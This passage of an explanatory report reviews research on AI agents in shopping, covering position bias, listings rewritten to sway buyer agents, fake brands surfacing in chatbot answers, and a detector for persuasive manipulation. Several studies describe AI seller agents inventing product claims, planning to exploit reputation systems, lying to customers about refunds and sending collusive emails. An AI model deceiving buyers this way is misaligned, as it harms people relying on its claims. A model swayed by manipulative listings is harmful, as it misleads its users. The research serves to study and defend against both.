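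Whether ITIF is right depends largely on how often and how quickly Google separates these sections. The longer this takes, the more the owners of parasite pages can earn before moving to another site. Google has given no timetable and says only that it "may" separate a section. The change also leaves Google's automated ranking systems in place (The Next Web, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*), so some publishers may still lose traffic.

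The publishers' complaint also has some merit, even if most of the pages Google demoted were spam. A newspaper cannot easily do without Google's traffic, and Google wrote the rule, judged violations and heard appeals. Mediation gives publishers some protection against mistakes without requiring Google to accept every sponsored page.

Researchers have an unusual chance to measure the harm because the same page can now rank in Berlin but be missing from search results in Boston. They could track affected pages in both places from before 30 August and compare the changes with those for similar pages that Google had not penalised. They could also ask people to rate the results without telling them which region they came from.

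## Experiments and field data on AI systems that choose products

AI systems can now choose products for shoppers and sometimes buy them. OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025. These systems, known as buyer agents, read descriptions, ratings and labels before picking an item, so sellers gain from any wording that makes an agent pick their product. Writing pages or listings so that AI systems will cite or recommend them is called generative engine optimisation. Some of it is real improvement, such as stating a kettle's capacity, and some is gaming. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy were already debating in forums how to optimise for AI, and ChatGPT supplied a large share of the site's referral traffic.

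### A mock shop with AI customers

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to find out what buyer agents respond to. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. The researchers gave an AI model a picture of the page and asked it to pick something that would suit a typical person. They tested three models from 2025 in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products, assigned labels at random and varied prices, ratings and review counts to separate the effect of each from the product's own appeal.

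If position had no effect, a model would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The table shows the rates that the study's estimates imply instead.

| Model | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

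All three models favoured the top row, but the best position within it differed by model. For sellers, the top left corner was excellent when customers used GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average when they used Claude Sonnet 4.

The next table shows how often a model would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The last two rows are calculated from the study's estimates.

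| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The "Sponsored" label reduced a product's sales only when its position on the page stayed the same. An advertisement can still be profitable if it moves the product up the page.

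The effect of ratings matters more for gaming because sellers can raise their ratings by buying fake reviews. An extra tenth of a star doubled the chance that GPT-4.1 would choose a product, and the model had no information on the page about whether a rating was genuine. Buyer agents like this would therefore leave the market for fake reviews intact and might make it more profitable.

These tests had no correct answer, because nobody measured which product would suit a buyer best. Allouah and colleagues also ran tests that did, using listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper item in about 9% of trials. When one item's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. A seller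 who makes a small but real improvement may therefore gain nothing from it.

### Prompts, reasoning and model updates

Customers could not easily remove the position bias. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture. Telling them to put price first worked better, making them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained.

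A model update can also change the bias unintentionally. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the bias switched from the bottom row to the top one. The figures for these three models are therefore a poor guide to what current models would choose.

More recent work suggests that position matters less when a model reasons for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five language models with field data on human shoppers, over 7,000 sessions. The AI agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it did for people. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choice mainly when they used little reasoning effort.

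Wadi and Ma conclude that a listing's content may matter more than its position. If so, sellers have less reason to pay for position and more reason to work on the ratings, labels and wording that the agent reads. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also reports large, predictable shifts in AI agents' choices when researchers varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a web shop.

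### Rewriting one seller's description

Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller could gain by changing only a product's description. They had each buyer model choose 200 times in each category, with the products in shuffled positions. Then they picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once, and asked a second AI model to rewrite its description to appeal to the buyer. They gave this model the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

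After the rewrites, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category. The other six had large gains, including 21.8 points for a mouse pad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini.

Whether the rewrite counts as gaming depends on the new text. The mouse pad itself did not change, so buyers gained only if the new text explained it better, which the study did not measure. The seller in the experiment also knew its rivals' exact market shares, which real sellers have to estimate.

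Every point of market share that a seller gained came from a competitor. If all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, much of the gain might cancel out, and each would still bear the cost of keeping up. The experiment changed only one listing at a time, so it did not measure how large this effect would be.

### Converting a sales claim into a price

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure in money how strongly a claim affects a model's choice. Market share is a poor measure of this, because it cannot rise any further once the model chooses the product with the claim every time. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and features, and add one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is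 the sentence's "price-equivalent". They vary which product carries the sentence and which appears first, so that neither can explain the result.

The table gives the values for GPT-4o, a model from 2024 on which they ran the full set of tests.

| Added sentence | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Vague claim to be popular | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best-seller claim with a large number of customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
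| The same with a very large number | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommendation by relevant experts | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Low stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Share of buyers who keep the item, against the share who return it | 22.3% | Over 26% |

A best-seller claim worth 12.9% would offset a price difference of about $17 on $130 headphones. The neutral fact also won nearly every time at equal prices, so it and the best-seller claim would have appeared equally strong in a test without price changes. Such a test can also rank claims in the wrong order. At equal prices, the low-stock notice won 95% of the time and the positive wording about returns won 72%, but GPT-4o stopped choosing the low-stock product after its price rose by less than 2%.

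The wording about returns is the clearest sign of a bias because both listings gave the same information. One stated that nine in ten buyers kept the item, and the other that one in ten returned it. A large number of customers or an expert's recommendation can be real evidence of quality, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the seller writes these claims, and a false customer count, unlike a fake review, costs nothing to produce. The models in this test had no way to check it.

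GPT-4o was not fooled by every claim that sounded authoritative. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

A claim's price-equivalent, the price increase that would cancel out its effect, depends on how sensitive the model is to price as well as on the claim. In a simple version, if the claim adds a to the product's appeal and each 1% increase in price subtracts b, the price-equivalent is a/b per cent. If a is 10, the price-equivalent is 10% for a model with b = 1 and 50% for a model with b = 0.2, although the claim adds the same amount of appeal in both cases.

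Some of the differences between models in the study arose from how strongly each model reacted to price. The best-seller claim with a large number of customers offset a price increase of 1.8% for Claude Sonnet and 13.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, but Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product at more than double the price. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. It seems to have barely reacted to price, so its result is weak evidence of the claim's strength.

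The same reasoning may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the mock shop. For two of the models in the mock shop, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. In Buecheler and colleagues' test, appearing first offset a price difference of at most 3.2% for the models that were sensitive to price. Price can settle the choice between two otherwise identical products, but a 10% price rise loses a product only about an eighth of its sales when it is one of eight that differ in many ways. A claim might therefore offset a much larger price difference in a real shop than the table suggests.

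The exact percentages are also uncertain because each category had only six pairs of products and most claims had only one wording. The value of the best-seller claim that cited a large number of customers ranged from 10% to more than 26%, depending on which two headphones were compared. The finding that some claims are worth many times more than others is more reliable.

### AI choices and Amazon's default seller

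Several merchants often sell the same item on Amazon, and the company's "Buy Box" algorithm selects one offer as the default. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared Amazon's selections with the choices AI models made from the same real sets of competing offers. The models often chose differently, giving more weight to ratings and price, while Amazon heavily favoured offers that it sold or shipped itself. An earlier study found a similar gap between Amazon's choices and those of human participants.

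Khan and colleagues suggest that buyer agents could counteract algorithms that serve the platform, and customers could steer the agents to some extent. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on cost.

Nobody measured whether the parcels arrived on time or the buyers were satisfied, so the disagreement doesn't show which choices were better. But it suggests how sellers' incentives would change. A merchant who wants to be Amazon's default has reason to pay for Amazon's shipping, which buyers may value, while one who wants to be chosen by an AI model has reason to cut the price, which helps buyers, or to raise its rating, which may not help them.

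The same researchers found that models also favour some well-known sources over others when the content is the same. Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries, so the preference partly reflected what the shop is known for. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this by using names that resemble a trusted brand's.

Android Authority, citing the *Guardian* and the scam-detection service Ask Silver, reported that copies of real shops' websites had appeared in ChatGPT's product suggestions. People who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details. One fake site imitated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley, which stopped trading as a separate business in January 2026 but still had customers looking for it. The report does not establish how common this was, or whether the scammers designed their pages for AI systems or for ordinary web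 searches.

### Self-ranking lists and invented brands

Companies have long published articles that list the best products in their own category and put themselves first. In May 2025 marketers noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, cited some of these articles as authorities, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. Lily Ray of the marketing firm Amsive called the tactic "remarkably simple". PPC Land doesn't report how often the tactic worked.

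As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then wrongly told users that he had won a hot dog championship in South Dakota. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a tip had led him to try it.

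Almost nobody searches for that topic, so his page had hardly any competition. The test shows that AI systems may repeat a claim from a single source with a stake in it when they find little else. It is much weaker evidence of how they handle claims about vacuum cleaners, because they can find thousands of reviews of those.

A test with an invented deodorant came closer to an ordinary purchase. Deana Burke, a marketer, set up a cheap website for the brand and published one article about it. Within about three weeks, ChatGPT and other models were recommending the deodorant, sometimes ahead of clinically tested brands, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026). According to a blog post by Dataiads, a marketing vendor, ChatGPT named the brand in all four answers to two narrow questions, but Claude and Gemini never did, and a real brand still dominated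 the answers to 13 broader questions. The two accounts conflict on whether any model besides ChatGPT recommended the deodorant.

The marketing agency Fractl also invented a company, and AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). That figure is the best result and may come from a very narrow question. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so one answer is weak evidence of what other users would see. Many marketing firms sell help with appearing in AI answers, which gives them a reason to publicise such results.

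Academic tests provide better evidence that sellers can influence live systems. Nestaas and co-authors found that specially written web pages could make commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its rivals' products. Buecheler and colleagues compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma because each seller gains by manipulating the assistant, but as more sellers do so, the assistant recommends every product less often.

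### Google's rules on manipulating AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google revised its spam policies to state that spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The sentence defining spam did not previously mention AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

The revision applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Google already banned hidden text, pages that show search engines different content from what people see, and mass-produced pages with little value to users. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google finds violations with automated systems and sometimes sends cases to human reviewers.

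The rules leave much to judgement. Google's documentation discourages "inauthentic mentions" of a product around the web, but marketers were unsure whether that covered a company that pays a blogger to mention it. A list that ranks its own publisher first is also hard to classify. It deceives readers if the company presents it as an independent test, but is closer to ordinary advertising if the company openly explains why it thinks its product is best. In the second case, an AI system that cites the list as a neutral source is partly at fault.

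Enforcement may take years to catch up. PPC Land points to Google's campaign against paid links, which websites bought to look more popular than they were. Google released Penguin, a major update against these links, in 2012 and was still extending its automated detection in December 2022. Paid mentions may be harder to detect because they leave no link to trace. Google's policy also covers only its own search engine, so it does not stop anyone from targeting ChatGPT.

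### Demoting manipulative listings without harming honest ones

A platform that uses an AI model to rank listings could reduce manipulation by shortening or rewriting every description before the model reads it, but this also removes honest information. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, instead try to identify manipulative listings and move them to the bottom of the ranking.

The first experiment used a strong form of attack, in which software revises a listing's text until an AI model ranks it first, for up to five attempts. Across 1,152 attacks on product listings and web pages, the share of targets in the top three rose from 17% to 57%. Most of the successful texts consisted of arguments to persuade the reader instead of descriptions of the product. One moved a car hose from tenth place to first with a story about trying several brands and finding the others worse.

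Their detector uses a second AI model to score each text for five kinds of persuasion, including claims of popularity, attacks on competitors and stories that lead to a verdict. One high score is usually enough to demote a text. The detector caught 90% of one type of attack and 96% of the other, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

The researchers compared the methods on 240 of the attacks, 105 of which had succeeded.

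| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every description | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Shorten every description | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Detect and demote | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

Detection did far less damage to honest sellers, but wrongly flagging 1.2% of honest listings is still a problem in a large marketplace. If 1% of a million listings were manipulative, the detector would catch about 9,300 of those 10,000 but also flag about 11,900 honest ones, so most of the listings it demoted would be honest. Yu and colleagues record the reason for every flag so that sellers can appeal, but those reasons could also teach dishonest sellers what to avoid.

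The detector also missed almost all manipulation that didn't rely on arguments. It caught fewer than 3% of rewrites that only sounded more certain or added made-up statistics, and fewer than 1% of texts that claimed a product suited every conceivable use. These methods improved a product's rank less often than the strongest attacks did, but sellers could turn to them if the strongest ones stopped working. Shortening the strongest attacks to the length of an honest description reduced their success rate from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%, but the detector at its usual setting stopped few of the shortened attacks that still worked.

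The detector caught at least 97% of both types of attack on Amazon product listings, but only 50% of one type and 77% of the other on web pages. It would therefore probably do worse against self-ranking lists than its overall figures suggest. The researchers used the same AI model to write the attacks, rank the items and detect the manipulation, which may have made detection easier. However, a stronger model from the same company gave similar results on a sample of the product listings.

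The detector's main weakness is that it assesses how a text persuades, not whether it is true. A good blender whose listing names three genuine awards could lose its place, while one with an invented statistic keeps it. Platforms could reduce this problem by checking claims against records that sellers don't write. A marketplace already has sales and return figures for the blender, so it could give the AI model those figures in place of the seller's.

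Sellers would find it harder to get a rival demoted for the text of its listing than penalized for fake reviews, because they cannot normally edit each other's descriptions. But listings can be hijacked, so a marketplace would still need to confirm who wrote the text before demoting the product.

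## Experiments on AI systems that write for sellers

Sellers can also have an AI model write and update their listings. In their test, Allouah and colleagues told the model that rewrote descriptions not to invent features. Real vendors may tell a model only to win more customers. If exaggeration works, the model may use it, and a vendor could end up gaming a marketplace without meaning to deceive anyone.

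### A market of real tools

AI agents often get data from tools that outside vendors publish, and they choose a tool by reading its description. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from ten tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. The tools came from Apify, an online store for such software. All ten Amazon tools were advertised as sources of Amazon data, but one was a database of merchants' contact details, and others collected only reviews or bestseller lists.

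The researchers first tested every tool on 30 Amazon products, checking 12 fields for each, such as price and bestseller rank, for a total of 360 questions. They did the same with 30 Instagram accounts. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four could answer none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would have succeeded 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

Buyer agents then picked one tool for each question. They saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters, in a new random order each time, without prices, reviews or vendors' names. Each tool had a seller agent, which could see the vendor's original description, one real example of the tool's output, every rival's description and how often buyers had just chosen each tool. Its instructions were to get the tool selected more often in the next round, and they did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The first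 round used the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the 19 later rounds.

Tang and colleagues ran 20 of these markets, one for each combination of two platforms, two buyer agents and five seller models. All ten sellers in a market used the same model.

The researchers counted two kinds of bad claim. An advertised field is "unsupported" if it is missing from the example output that the seller saw, and "overclaimed" if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the products or accounts. Counting unsupported claims measures honesty, and counting overclaims measures accuracy. If a tool's example output includes a brand name but the tool finds the brand for only 10 of the 30 products, advertising brand names is an overclaim, although the seller had some evidence for it. If the example lacks a star rating that the tool returns for 25 other products, advertising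 ratings is unsupported but accurate.

### More claims under every model

The number of fields that descriptions claimed grew in all 20 markets, a process Tang and colleagues call toolflation. Overclaiming also rose under every seller model. The average number of overclaimed fields in an Amazon description rose from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

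The models differed even more in how many claims they made that their own evidence did not support. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final descriptions contained an average of 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. The other four models averaged at most 0.8 on either platform, while the vendors' original descriptions averaged 0.5 on Amazon and 0 on Instagram.

The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool and how often their chosen tool could answer the question. The ranges cover the two buyer agents, and the figures for the seller models are averages over the last five rounds.

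| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Amazon | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
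| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% | 29–31% | 40% |

The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of buyers' choices in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. This hurt its vendor, but under the first four models it did little harm to buyers, because they chose other tools that could also answer the questions. Buyers were more successful at the end than at the start in 11 of those 16 markets. Much of the rewriting was real improvement, since a description that lists the fields a tool returns helps buyers choose, but some of it was gaming.

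With Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

### How copied descriptions stopped helping buyers

The Gemini sellers copied the wording and the list of fields from the descriptions buyers had chosen most often. In one Amazon round, six tool descriptions opened with the same sentence as the product tool description the sellers had copied.

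A claim helps a buyer only if tools that can't deliver are less likely to make it than tools that can. Suppose two of ten tools can return a product's bestseller rank. If only those two advertise this feature, a buyer who picks either one succeeds. If all ten advertise it, a buyer who picks among them has a 20% chance of success, and reading the descriptions more carefully doesn't help.

The buyer agents had little other information to use, so they relied on position, a bias that earlier tests had also found. They chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The order was random, so this was much like picking a tool at random. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

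The database of merchants' contact details shows why a seller would keep misdescribing its product. The database could not answer any of the questions, and in one market no buyer chose it while its description was roughly accurate. From the fourth round, its seller presented it as a tool for collecting product details, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it until the description imitated the product tools again.

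The measure of buyers' success is unusually reliable because it comes from running the tools rather than from an AI judge. An AI model did identify which fields each description claimed, but a second model from another company agreed with 97% to 99% of its decisions on a random sample.

The market was much simpler than a real store. Buyers had no brands, ratings or past experience to go by. Each question began a new session, so a buyer agent that had picked a useless tool could pick it again, whereas a real customer would probably stop using it. The collapse therefore shows what can happen when buyers can rely only on what sellers tell them. Every seller in the markets that collapsed used the same model, so it is unclear how much damage one or two such sellers would do among eight honest ones.

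### Telling sellers to be honest

Tang and colleagues repeated the Amazon market for ten rounds with different instructions. When they told the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned, buyers' success averaged 94% in the last five rounds, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When they told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, success averaged 30%. Sellers using GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much the same under all three instructions.

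Honesty instructions were much less effective in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). AI merchants listed products from real brand catalogues after the researchers had hidden some of each product's true attributes. A merchant could leave the gaps, guess correctly or invent something, such as a claim that the product was organic. When merchants were under pressure to beat rivals, the full record did not support 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model, despite their being told to be honest.

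Yang and colleagues then tried six ways of wording the instruction, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about the penalty for false claims made a substantial difference, and only for two of the four models.

Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues used older models, explicitly pressed them to win, and had them sell products that were hard to distinguish with honest claims. Tang and colleagues never combined the honesty instruction with the one about revenue, so they did not test whether models would still follow the first when given both.

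### Training on customers' approval

A vendor can also train a model on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Each model wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who each compared two pitches for the same product, explained their thoughts and chose one.

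El and Zou used two training methods:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. It then adjusts the model to make text like the winner more likely.
- **Text feedback** does the same but also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. A customer might like the description of a watch's battery and find the rest too pushy, which a bare choice doesn't reveal.

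Neither method rewards lying. But the customers never saw the original product description, so an attractive false claim could help a pitch win.

The study's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different training methods. "Sales" here means the share of simulated customers' choices that the trained model won against its untrained version. An even contest would give 50%, and the trained Llama model won about 56.3%. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%.

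The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low level. An AI judge flagged 2.28% of the pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards, or about three more per thousand. These figures are averages of three runs of the judge, and in two of the runs the share was the same before and after training. By itself, this result is weak evidence that training made the model less honest.

The evidence is better for all the sales tests together. El and Zou repeated the tests with customers defined by age, income and similar traits. The share of flagged pitches rose in all eight combinations of customer type, model and training method. The clearest increase, from 2.44% to 3.58%, was for Llama with text feedback and customers defined by these traits. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone was not in the product description.

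The judge evaluated pitches somewhat indirectly, by checking whether they would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive practices, not whether each claim appeared in the product description. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but that sample is too small to establish whether the judge could detect a change of a third of a percentage point.

The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. When 38 participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices. Participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy but didn't buy anything, so the test could not show whether disappointed customers would come back.

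El and Zou also trained the models to write social media posts about news articles. Simulated users chose Qwen's posts 7.5 percentage points more often than an even split would give, while the share of its posts containing numbers that were not in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. That share fell for Llama. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate, and the effect can depend on the model and the audience.

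### Weaknesses that AI sellers planned to exploit

Ratings can restrain sellers who expect to need a good reputation later. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (May 2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues simulated such a market. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played all ten sellers and all ten buyers. The researchers ran the ten-round simulation five times under each set of rules.

A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who sold a poor product as a good one therefore made $6, rather than the $4 from selling a good product honestly, and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers discovered the quality after purchase and left a thumbs up or down.

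In every round, the researchers asked each seller a two-choice question about each of five weaknesses of reputation systems. The sellers did not remember these questions later.

| Weakness | The plan that counted as exploitation | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final round | Switch to poor products because no reputation remains to protect | 100% |
| Re-entry | Start again under a new identity after many bad reviews | 63% |
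| Opening rounds | Sell poor products before buyers know the seller | 43% |
| Cheap reputation | Cut prices to build a high rating quickly | 23% |
| Delayed ratings | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16% |

The answers suggest that these sellers protected their reputation mainly when they expected to use it. Real Amazon sellers can also abandon an account, so the first two weaknesses matter outside the simulation.

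But the questions pushed sellers towards these answers. The question about re-entry asked them to assume they had already committed fraud and had a ruined reputation. Cutting prices to earn good ratings isn't necessarily dishonest, and sellers in this market could not set prices anyway. The instructions also said sellers could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, which is closer to permitting false advertising than to being silent about honesty.

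The sellers' actions are better evidence than their stated intentions. They changed identity about 11 times per run. In the main comparison, about 46 of the 357 products sold per run were poor ones advertised as good. The exact level is uncertain because Lei and colleagues report a much higher count of false listings elsewhere in the paper, about 132 per run.

Reputation also mattered less in this market than it usually does, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, including those from sellers with bad ratings. Cheating was therefore the most profitable choice in every round, but GPT-4o cheated in only about 13% of sales, which shows some restraint.

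### Stakes and penalties

Lei and colleagues tested a safeguard called a warrant. A seller could stake $8 on a claim that a product was good, and a buyer who received a poor one could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above 1/4. Like Taobao's open rebates, a warrant costs honest sellers less than dishonest ones.

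Deceptive sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run when sellers could offer warrants, and both buyers and sellers were better off. The warrants were optional, so a dishonest seller could leave them off. The safeguard therefore depends on buyers being wary of products without one.

The researchers then sent the sellers messages about financial trouble. Warrants reduced deceptive sales per run from 7.4 to 0 when the message was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1 when it was about debt. When the message described a price war, deceptive sales fell only from 9.8 to 8, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Oddly, sellers under financial pressure cheated much less than those in the original market, even without warrants. But they could also talk to one another, unlike the original sellers, so the comparison doesn't show how pressure alone affects honesty.

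Warrants require someone to verify each disputed claim. Yang and colleagues instead designed a penalty based only on the rate of complaints, since a platform often cannot tell whether a product is really organic. The penalty to a seller's reputation is

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a threshold, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. In their market, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 7% of buyers pays nothing, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Above the threshold, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none. The researchers assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each false claim by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints.

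Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under penalties without a threshold. But the penalty alone barely changed what the AI merchants wrote. When the researchers also sent merchants a note after their reputation dropped, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop, false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Platforms may therefore have to prompt AI sellers to consider why their sales have fallen, though people may work this out unprompted.

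### Whether to test models as sellers

Tang and colleagues argue that developers should test models as sellers before deploying them in that role. Most honesty tests check whether a model deceives the person it is talking to, but a seller agent can be honest with its vendor and still mislead buyers it never talks to. The proposed test would give a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, but no instruction about honesty. The model's score would depend on how many of its claims contradicted that information.

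Such a test could be quick. In all four markets with Gemini sellers, unsupported claims took at most three rewrites to exceed the highest level seen with any other model. This happened before buyers' success first fell or in the same round. The test would also be cheap, because the sellers accounted for only a small part of the experiment's $6,297 cost.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for customer-service agents that separates lies from mistakes. The researchers first asked each of 18 models a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund. If the model answered correctly, they gave it a business reason to withhold the refund, without telling it to lie, and checked what it told the customer. Some models rarely lied, while others lied in several kinds of dispute.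 Training for honesty reduced the lying, so developers whose model does badly on the test could improve it before release.

A model that scores well might not continue to do so, however. Each of El and Zou's training runs took only one or two hours on a single processor, so a vendor could train a model on sales figures after it had passed, perhaps without realising that this might make it less honest.

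Behaviour can also change with circumstances that a short test leaves out. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents had no instructions about honesty. An AI classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive, with factual claims checked against the simulator's records. The odds of such an email were about 1.6 times as high when an agent was short of stock, and higher by a similar amount when it had just received one from a competitor. These emails went to rivals, not customers, but they suggest that a seller agent should be tested during shortages and among dishonest competitors. More successful models were no more or less likely to send such emails, so buyers can't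 assume that a more capable seller agent will be more honest.

Testing models is useful even if one sentence about honesty in the instructions can be enough, because the vendor writes the instructions and may leave that sentence out. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that the sentence can fail under pressure. A test of the model's default behaviour would at least show a well-meaning vendor when extra instructions are needed.

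Platforms would do better to check claims against their own records. Tang and colleagues recommend that tool stores put a list of the fields each tool returns beside its description. This would work whether a person or any AI model wrote the listing, but marketplaces can rarely check ordinary goods so completely.

Testing also does little to stop vendors who want to cheat. The contact database won customers only when its description was false, so its vendor might use published test results to choose a model that writes false descriptions. Platforms could limit this by requiring sellers to use approved models, but they would have trouble telling which model wrote a 300-character description.
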